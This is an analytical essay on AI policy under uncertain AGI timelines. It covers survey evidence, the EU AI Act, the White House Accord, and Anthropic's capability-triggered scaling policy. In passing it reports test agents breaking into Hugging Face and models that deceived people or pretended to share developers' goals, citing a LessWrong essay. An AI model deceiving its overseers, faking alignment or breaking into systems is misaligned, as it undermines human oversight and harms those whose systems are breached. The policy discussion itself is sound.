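Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could become very capable, but they argue that its effects will arrive gradually enough for people to notice problems and respond. They therefore prefer "resilience", such as better computer security and incident reporting, to limits on who can have powerful models. They think such limits are hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. Drastic measures against superintelligence could do a lot of damage if AI turns out to be ordinary.

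The weak point of the "normal technology" view is its assumption that AI has to spread through society before it can do serious harm. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in a test, so a law about how customers use AI would not have covered them. The view's defenders can reply that the break-in was an ordinary failure that called for better security. That fairly describes the July incident, but it may not fit an attack by a more capable swarm of agents.

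Other critics think AGI is the wrong goal whatever its date. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that researchers use the term as if they agreed on its meaning when they don't. They call for specific goals, chosen with more public input. Their argument supports laws about hiring software or medical devices, where legislators can name the harm without predicting when AGI will arrive.

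However, an unknown date and a distant one support quite different policies. If AGI is fifty years away, a government can safely leave it for later. If nobody knows when it will come, it might come soon, and ignoring it is risky. Not knowing the date is a good reason to regulate present uses of AI, but it doesn't justify regulating only those.

Laws about present uses don't have to compete with laws about future machines. Talk of early dates may still draw attention away from present harms, but showing that would require evidence about people's behaviour. Under the Trump administration's March framework, states could keep general laws that protect children and prevent fraud, but should not regulate AI development. A supporter of rules for present uses might accept that division, while someone who expects superintelligence soon would think it gives up the most important part of regulation.

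Rules for present uses of AI have also met strong opposition. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the state had dropped important safety and testing requirements.

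### Don't delay, because the benefits are near

Kurzweil's argument against delay starts from what AI will do for health:

1. AI will soon prevent or cure many deadly diseases.
2. Broad restrictions would delay the cures and do little to stop people who want to cause harm.

If both premises hold, every year of delay costs lives, and governments should avoid broad restrictions.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil complained that medical regulation seriously delays defences against dangerous technology without preventing its malicious use. He wanted regulators to weigh the risks of new treatments against the known harm of waiting. He did accept a narrow ban on machines that could reproduce themselves in nature. In 2023 he declined to sign the pause letter. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a limit, that those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't, and that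 AI had enormous benefits to offer in medicine and other fields.

Amodei shares much of his optimism. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he wants to slow AI down. The two men disagree more about what a slowdown would achieve than about when the benefits will come.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI medicine would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. A one-year delay then costs 20 million lives. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

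$$\frac{20\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}} \approx 0.24 \text{ percentage points}$$

The benefit of a delay that cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would easily outweigh the harm, but a delay that rivals ignored might not reduce the risk at all, in which case it would only do harm. Both the benefit and the harm are uncertain, and the estimate of the harm is probably too high, because doctors and drug companies could go on using existing models during a slowdown and new drugs would still need years of trials.

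The date has little effect on this calculation. Postponing the cures by a year leads to about a year's worth of preventable deaths, whether the cures were due in 2032 or 2050. The date does affect who dies. Kurzweil, for example, is 78 and much more likely to benefit from a cure in 2032 than from one in 2050.

Kurzweil's claim that regulation mainly slows progress is too general to accept or reject. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe. Drug approval is closer to Kurzweil's example, because each product has to wait for permission. The June 2026 draft from Congress falls between the two. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes rules under which the largest developers would publish safety plans and hire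 independent auditors every six months. An audit might find a dangerous flaw without delaying a cure, while a six-month ban on training would delay everything that depends on the next model.

### Whether early rules can be corrected

People who want to regulate before the danger is clear have to assume that they can fix their mistakes later, and the 2023 pause letter is a reason to worry about that assumption. Its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", described a handful of possible systems at the time but would include many ordinary products by 2026. A permanent law with that threshold would have needed repeated changes.

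Laws can be hard to change once people depend on them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that favours light regulation, as saying of preemption that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because states keep adding different laws. Colorado, however, rewrote its law within two years. Whether the rewrite corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure depends on one's view of the original law.

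Waiting is also risky if the first serious accident can't be undone. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg who signed the pause letter, pointed out that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it. He thought that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". If he is right, a government should accept some badly designed early rules, since it can repeal a law more easily than it can recover control of a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many smaller failures first, which would make it safer to learn from experience.

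An expiry date can make early rules easier to correct. In the June draft, both the audit requirements and the freeze on state rules would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. This limit protects companies from a permanent mistake but gives less protection against a fast-moving danger, because states would have to wait for the freeze to end or persuade Congress to lift it.

### The White House Accord and Congress in December 2026

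The Trump administration chose voluntary promises rather than a slowdown or no rules at all. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

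The promises concern present risks, such as models that hack into systems or help someone make a biological weapon. They don't depend on a forecast of AGI, which may have made it easier for Amodei and Musk to sign alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The signatories left open whether to turn the steps into law later. People who want to slow AI down can cite the outside audits, while those who want to win the AI race can point out that Congress has passed nothing.

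The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hinton used the word as forecasters do when he described superintelligence as a few years away, but the new official term covers even a chatbot on a government website. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. Without a careful definition, an official could say that super intelligence arrived in 2026 and be correct under the order's terminology.

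On 3 December, officials met the companies to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines are short by the standards of legislation, but nobody can fine a company for missing them. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

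Congress may now go further. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still add stronger protections. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

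The new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Those duties would depend on what a company is doing, regardless of the year. Amodei, who worries about the next 12 months, could support them, and so could a legislator who doubts that AGI will arrive before 2050.

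## Whether near dates change opinion or crowd out present harms

In survey experiments, which show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, changing the predicted year had very little effect. Stories about human extinction did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, such as biased hiring software and fake videos. Researchers ran these experiments because campaigners for an AI slowdown hope a near date will make voters demand one, while critics fear it will make voters forget present harms. There is much less evidence about legislators and funders.

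### Telling people 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of whether a nearer date changes opinion. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of the three was given a different year, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group saw no timeline.

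Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, and funding for retraining and AI research. If people react more strongly to threats that feel close, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the most supportive of government action.

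Near dates generally neither changed opinion nor crowded out present harms. Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When they combined the three treatment groups and compared them with the control group, concern about technological unemployment was modestly higher, but policy preferences still did not change.

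According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the study, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date less than three years away. The release also claims that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result or the abstract, so it is safer to rely on the abstract.

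The time frame also made no significant difference in an earlier American survey, described in GovAI's *Trend across time*. Respondents were asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, either within 10, 20 or 50 years or with no time frame. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, so many Americans may already have had an early date in mind.

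In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden in 2024 and found that only 28.4 per cent thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who did generally expected it to take more than 20 years. Yet 33.9 per cent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Those beliefs can be consistent, but it seems more likely that many respondents had no settled view. Changing the predicted year may have so little effect partly because a new date means little to someone who thinks the event will never happen.

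### How large an effect the study could have missed

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there was no effect, or that the effect was too small for the study to detect. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that about half of people support, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{610} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{610}} \approx 0.029$$

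or 2.9 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or 5.6 points. If the 2026 and 2060 groups had supported a basic income equally, effects larger than 5.6 points in either direction would therefore be unlikely. If support had differed by 4 points, the result would still not be significant, but the true effect could be almost 10.

The study is therefore good evidence against a near date changing opinion greatly, for example by raising support for a policy from 50 to 65 per cent. It can't rule out a change of three points, which could decide a close referendum. Combining the three treatment groups narrows the margin to about 4.6 points, but that comparison tests the effect of reading about AI and jobs rather than the effect of the year.

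The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the 2060 result. If worry had risen by 6 points in the 2060 group and by 5 in the 2026 group, only the first rise would be statistically significant, though the two are nearly the same. Showing that 2060 is more alarming than 2026 requires comparing those two groups directly.

The study also tested only one short text. A voter who hears "2027" for months from company heads, senators and a Nobel laureate might react differently. The text was about losing jobs, so the result may not apply to warnings about losing control of AI. American opinion may also have changed since March 2024. AI mattered to many voters in the November 2026 elections, but that doesn't show that predicted dates contributed.

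### Messages that do change policy views

The content of a prediction about AI seems to affect opinion more than its date. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. A pessimistic statement about disappearing jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

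These effects are small enough that Menon and Zhang could have missed similar ones. With 610 people in each group, a study would detect a true effect of 6.7 points only about two times in three, and one of 4 points about three times in ten. Another possible explanation is that the fictitious politicians promised specific kinds of policy, such as protecting workers, while Menon and Zhang's texts contained only a forecast. People may need to hear a remedy as well as a threat before they change their minds about what the government should do.

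Even then, few people act. About 43 per cent of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3 per cent did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians were slow to campaign on AI.

When Golin and Rauh told workers how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation, the workers became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Most of the effect came from people whose risk was higher than they had thought. A nurse can't learn anything comparable about her own job from a predicted year for "transformative AI".

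Opinions about policy can change without fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that people who used generative AI felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but supported more progressive social policies. This is a problem for the simple theory that near dates frighten people into demanding protection.

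The theory has some support. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to favour slowing its development or banning some advanced systems. But this is only a correlation, and a general distrust of technology, for example, could produce both attitudes. The paper also cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology.

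Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on about a thousand people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure and that people respond better to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Their reasons include that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth, which most early dates depend on.

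### The case that near dates crowd out present harms

A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. A near date favors the future danger in this competition because it sets a deadline that present harms lack. AI companies may welcome this, because rules for a machine that doesn't exist yet cost them nothing today. If all this is right, people whom AI already harms can lose protection without anyone deciding that they don't matter.

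A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a milder version of this argument from a British House of Lords committee. The committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article adds that poorer countries can be left out of both debates, since neither extinction nor a list of near-term harms drawn up in rich countries describes their situation well. In Kenya, for example, misinformation was already a serious problem before language models.

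All these arguments depend on a causal link that is hard to show. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. For instance, critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, present harms wouldn't necessarily get less attention, because a bigger industry may also attract more scrutiny.

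Predictions of a near singularity could draw public concern, legislators' time and research money away from present harms, but these three are limited in different ways. People can become more worried about both at once, and a foundation can raise its budget, but a parliament has only so much time in a year. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms

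The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that saw none, each participant saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

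In the first experiment, participants then rated only whether AI could cause various outcomes. That rating mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment the researchers asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the last experiment. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference in points.

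| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are increases. Extinction stories also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So the headlines affected people, but mostly not in the way the crowding-out claim predicts.

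The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the impact of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives even if nothing had an effect. They therefore adjusted for the number of tests, which gave the fall a p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. Missing it so narrowly is not enough reason on its own to dismiss the result.

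The third experiment gives a better reason to doubt it. It had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, and the rating of impact rose slightly. The published p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the effect could still exist only among British people.

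Rating risks also doesn't require people to choose between them. Someone can rate both extinction and biased software an eight but have time to write to a legislator about only one. Participants saw the headlines once, whereas the critics worry mainly about years of coverage. The experiments varied the kind of danger but not the predicted year. Menon and Zhang's results give little reason to think that adding a year would have changed much, but no participant in either study had to choose between a dated catastrophe and a present harm.

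People were still concerned about present uses of AI more than two years after the extinction warnings of 2023. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety first than rules that put innovation first. This preference was about equally strong in all three settings. It was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant. The survey had no questions about superintelligence, so it can't show how people would rank present uses against it, but the result would be odd if extinction stories had left people unconcerned about present uses.

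### What the laws cover

Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people describe AI in human terms, makes this point. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. If so, legislators might write laws about future machines and neglect the use of AI in hiring, policing and credit.

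The European Union's AI Act is mostly about present uses. Of the 113 articles adopted in 2024, 53 cover definitions, institutions and other general rules. The other 60 fall into the following groups.

| Subject | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 5 | 1 |
| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing | 6–49 | 44 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 50 | 1 |
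| General-purpose models | 51–56 | 6 |
| Supervising and fining developers of those models | 88–94 and 101 | 8 |

It would be hard to describe the EU AI Act as a law about superintelligence. Only four articles (51, 52, 55 and 90) deal mainly with general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". This count is crude, because one strict article can matter more than ten procedural ones. The high-risk rules also take effect later than those for general-purpose models.

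The Act's history provides a rough test of crowding out because talk of extinction became prominent while legislators were working on the bill. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had 85 articles, four banned practices and no chapter on general-purpose models. By 2024 legislators had added that chapter and doubled the number of banned practices to eight. Bullock and colleagues mention one of the new bans, on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Attention to frontier models therefore did not prevent legislators from strengthening some rules on present uses, although they did weaken the high-risk rules by exempting some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

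Disputes over frontier rules can also endanger rules for present uses. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, which threatened to delay the whole EU AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal that December. If they had failed, people would have lost protection against present harms because of an argument about the most powerful models.

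American states have also legislated mainly about present uses of AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted by July 2025, though some are only resolutions or plans for further study. The measures include a New York requirement for state agencies to publish lists of their automated decision tools and a North Dakota ban on using AI-powered robots to stalk people. In all of 2025, only two states, California and New York, enacted laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

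These counts can't show how many rules on present uses of AI states would have passed if nobody had talked about superintelligence. But when such rules have failed, there has often been a more obvious cause. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI discrimination law, which the state later weakened, and neither needed a forecast of superintelligence to do so. The White House framework of March 2026 would block state rules on AI development while sparing some on present uses, which is the reverse of what the critics fear.

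### Legislators' time and research money

It is hard to tell from the final text of a law how legislators spent their time. The clearest sign of crowding out comes from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk were about misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms, which is a reasonable way to divide the work if they actually do it.

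The Biden administration divided its attention more evenly. Its executive order that same week covered dangerous models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. A stronger test would compare the hours legislative committees spent on each subject before and after 2023. It would also have to account for growing interest in AI overall, because the hours spent on present harms could rise even as their share fell.

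There is a little evidence about research money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after leading researchers and company heads warned that AI could cause human extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That raised the group's annual support from the foundation from about $114,000 to $443,000. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

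These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but two organisations are a tiny sample, and a foundation may have planned its 2023 grants before the extinction warnings. Funding for research on catastrophic risks may also have grown faster than funding for work on present harms. Government research budgets would be a better test of crowding out, because a ministry with a fixed sum for AI research has to take money from one project to pay for another.

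## How to write rules when the date is uncertain

A rule applies only some time after it is first proposed, so if powerful AI is three years away, a large new statute proposed today will probably apply too late. Some rules need no predicted date because they take effect when something observable happens, such as an AI system showing a dangerous ability. These rules can still take effect too late, and it is often hard to tell whether the condition has been met.

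### The EU AI Act's lead time

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (Council of the EU, *Timeline artificial intelligence*). The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from *Article 113 entry into force and application*.

| Rules | Apply from | Years after the proposal |
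|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Most other rules | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7.3 |

Counting from the formal proposal leaves out the preparation. The European Parliament's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) starts with a 2018 Commission policy paper, and counting from there would add about three years to every row.

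The European Commission originally expected all the rules to apply by August 2027. In July 2026, legislators passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to write technical standards showing developers how to comply. Member states also have to set up authorities before the rules can be enforced, so much of the lead time comes after the vote.

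The Commission's first draft of the delay, in November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and set final dates in case the standards were late, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. The law that passed has only fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another delay and letting the duties start before companies know how to meet them.

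Legislators adopted the amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it. It added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. A government that already has an AI law can evidently add to it in about a year, although a short amendment is much easier to agree on than a new system of regulation.

### What a three-year delay costs

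Suppose a government can start work on a rule now or D years from now, and the rule takes L years to come into force. It will then apply either L or L + D years from now. The choice matters only if the event the rule is meant for happens between those two dates, since both versions would be too late for an earlier event and in time for a later one.

Let S(t) be the chance that the event has not happened t years from now. The chance that starting now makes a difference is then

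$$P = S(L) - S(L + D)$$

The example compares two forecasts and assumes that, in each, the event has the same chance of happening every year until it does. The early forecast has a median three years away, so S(t) = 2^(−t/3). The cautious forecast gives a 40 per cent chance within 24 years, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply for AGI by 2050, so S(t) = 0.6^(t/24). The delay D is three years, the length of the freeze on state AI rules in the House draft of June 2026.

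For most of the AI Act, the lead time L is 5.3 years. On the early forecast, there is a 29.4 per cent chance that the event has not happened after 5.3 years and a 14.7 per cent chance that it has not happened after 8.3 years. The chance that it happens between those two times is therefore about 15 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other lead times.

| Lead time | Example | Early forecast | Cautious forecast |
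|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | White House Accord, from signing to first deadline | 47% | 6% |
| 1 year | Bans added to the AI Act in 2026 | 40% | 6% |
| 5.3 years | Most of the AI Act | 15% | 6% |
| 7.3 years | AI Act rules for high-risk AI inside products | 9% | 5% |

Someone who switches from the cautious forecast to the early one should think it two and a half times as important to start a slow statute now, but more than six times as important to start a one-year rule. The increase is smaller for the statute because the early forecast gives a 71 per cent chance that the event happens before the statute applies, even if work begins today.

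Fast rules, such as the voluntary White House Accord, are often weaker. Suppose a government can start either the one-year rule or the statute now, but must leave the other for three years. On the early forecast, it should start with the one-year rule if that rule would prevent at least 37 per cent as much harm as the statute (15/40, calculated before rounding). On the cautious forecast, the threshold is 91 per cent, so the government should usually start with the statute.

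An extremely early date makes a slow statute less urgent. If the median is one year away, starting the 5.3-year statute now has a 2 per cent chance of making a difference, because the event will almost certainly come first. That chance peaks at only 16 per cent, when the median is about four and a half years away.

These inputs are illustrative, and the results depend on the assumption of a constant chance. If the event were certain to happen within six years and equally likely at any point in that period, the median would still be three years away, but the figures would be 12 per cent for the statute and 50 per cent for the one-year rule, an even greater contrast. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough that nobody is close to making might give it almost no chance of arriving within a decade, and would lose little by waiting three years to start either rule.

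The calculation also treats a late rule as useless, which is too harsh for rules such as liability law, since accidents can still happen after AGI arrives. And it leaves out the benefits of waiting, such as knowing more about the technology. If acting early has a cost, the harm prevented must be more than 1/P times that cost. For the one-year rule, 1/P is 2.5 on the early forecast and more than 16 on the cautious one. A rule that costs little unless the danger appears is therefore much easier to justify to people who expect AGI late.

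### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when AI systems show a specified ability, whatever the year. Legislators who disagree about the date can still pass the rule early, and it places little burden on developers if the ability never appears.

AI companies have used this idea in "if-then commitments". In the form Karnofsky (2024) describes, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such promises as a way to prepare for sudden new risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily.

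Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched each capability threshold with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 the company activated the third level, which includes filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies with similar policies and say these policies influenced laws in California, New York and the EU.

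The tests have been the main weakness. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. When in doubt, the company has applied the stricter safeguards. That is a sensible rule for one developer, but uncertain results are weak evidence for persuading governments or rivals to act.

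The threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, was no easier to measure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

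It is already hard to tell how close the new threshold is. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is similar to the threshold, but METR compared the recent pace with a later period than the threshold's 2018–2024 baseline.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

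Some of the safeguards for later thresholds might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft by foreign governments "currently not possible". And Williams and Freund point out that a company that has to pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't reached it.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. But it used to promise strong safeguards unless its rivals were careless,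 and it now promises the strongest ones only if its rivals are careful or far behind.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely consider this a broken promise, and some conclude that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think an honest policy is better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome its new public reports on risk. But they also note that a pause is a believable warning because the company makes a sacrifice to give it, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends releasing the model anyway would cause much less alarm.

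Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without having promised to. By the end of November 2026 it had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and postponed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. No threshold required the slowdown, and Amodei said no incident had caused it. A company can therefore pause without a trigger, but outsiders cannot make it do so again.

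A law could solve part of the problem by binding domestic competitors too. Amodei's November proposal includes such a rule. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("The head of Anthropic proposes limits on training models") describes it as a power to block the training or use of a model whose abilities exceed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. But neither a law like this nor a complete ban, such as the one in Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill, would make the tests any clearer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and someone would have to decide whether a model fits that description before anyone built it.

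Companies could also learn to satisfy the inspectors without becoming safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that any company could game a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own decisions. The separation may be innocent, since a legal filing has different requirements, but it shows why a regulator would need access to more than the filing.

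### Whether a trigger fires too late

The main objection to capability triggers is that it may be too late to prepare once a model shows a dangerous ability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint. It lists promises someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause now, as if they had made such a promise.

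One reply is that people in 2020 could easily have chosen the wrong warning signs. Anthropic changed its mind about one of its own, a threshold in its first policy for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that calls for more tests, because it no longer thought the abilities it had specified required stronger safeguards. This may have been a reasonable correction, but a company that wanted to avoid its obligations would also raise a threshold as its models approached it. Someone other than the company should therefore have to approve such changes.

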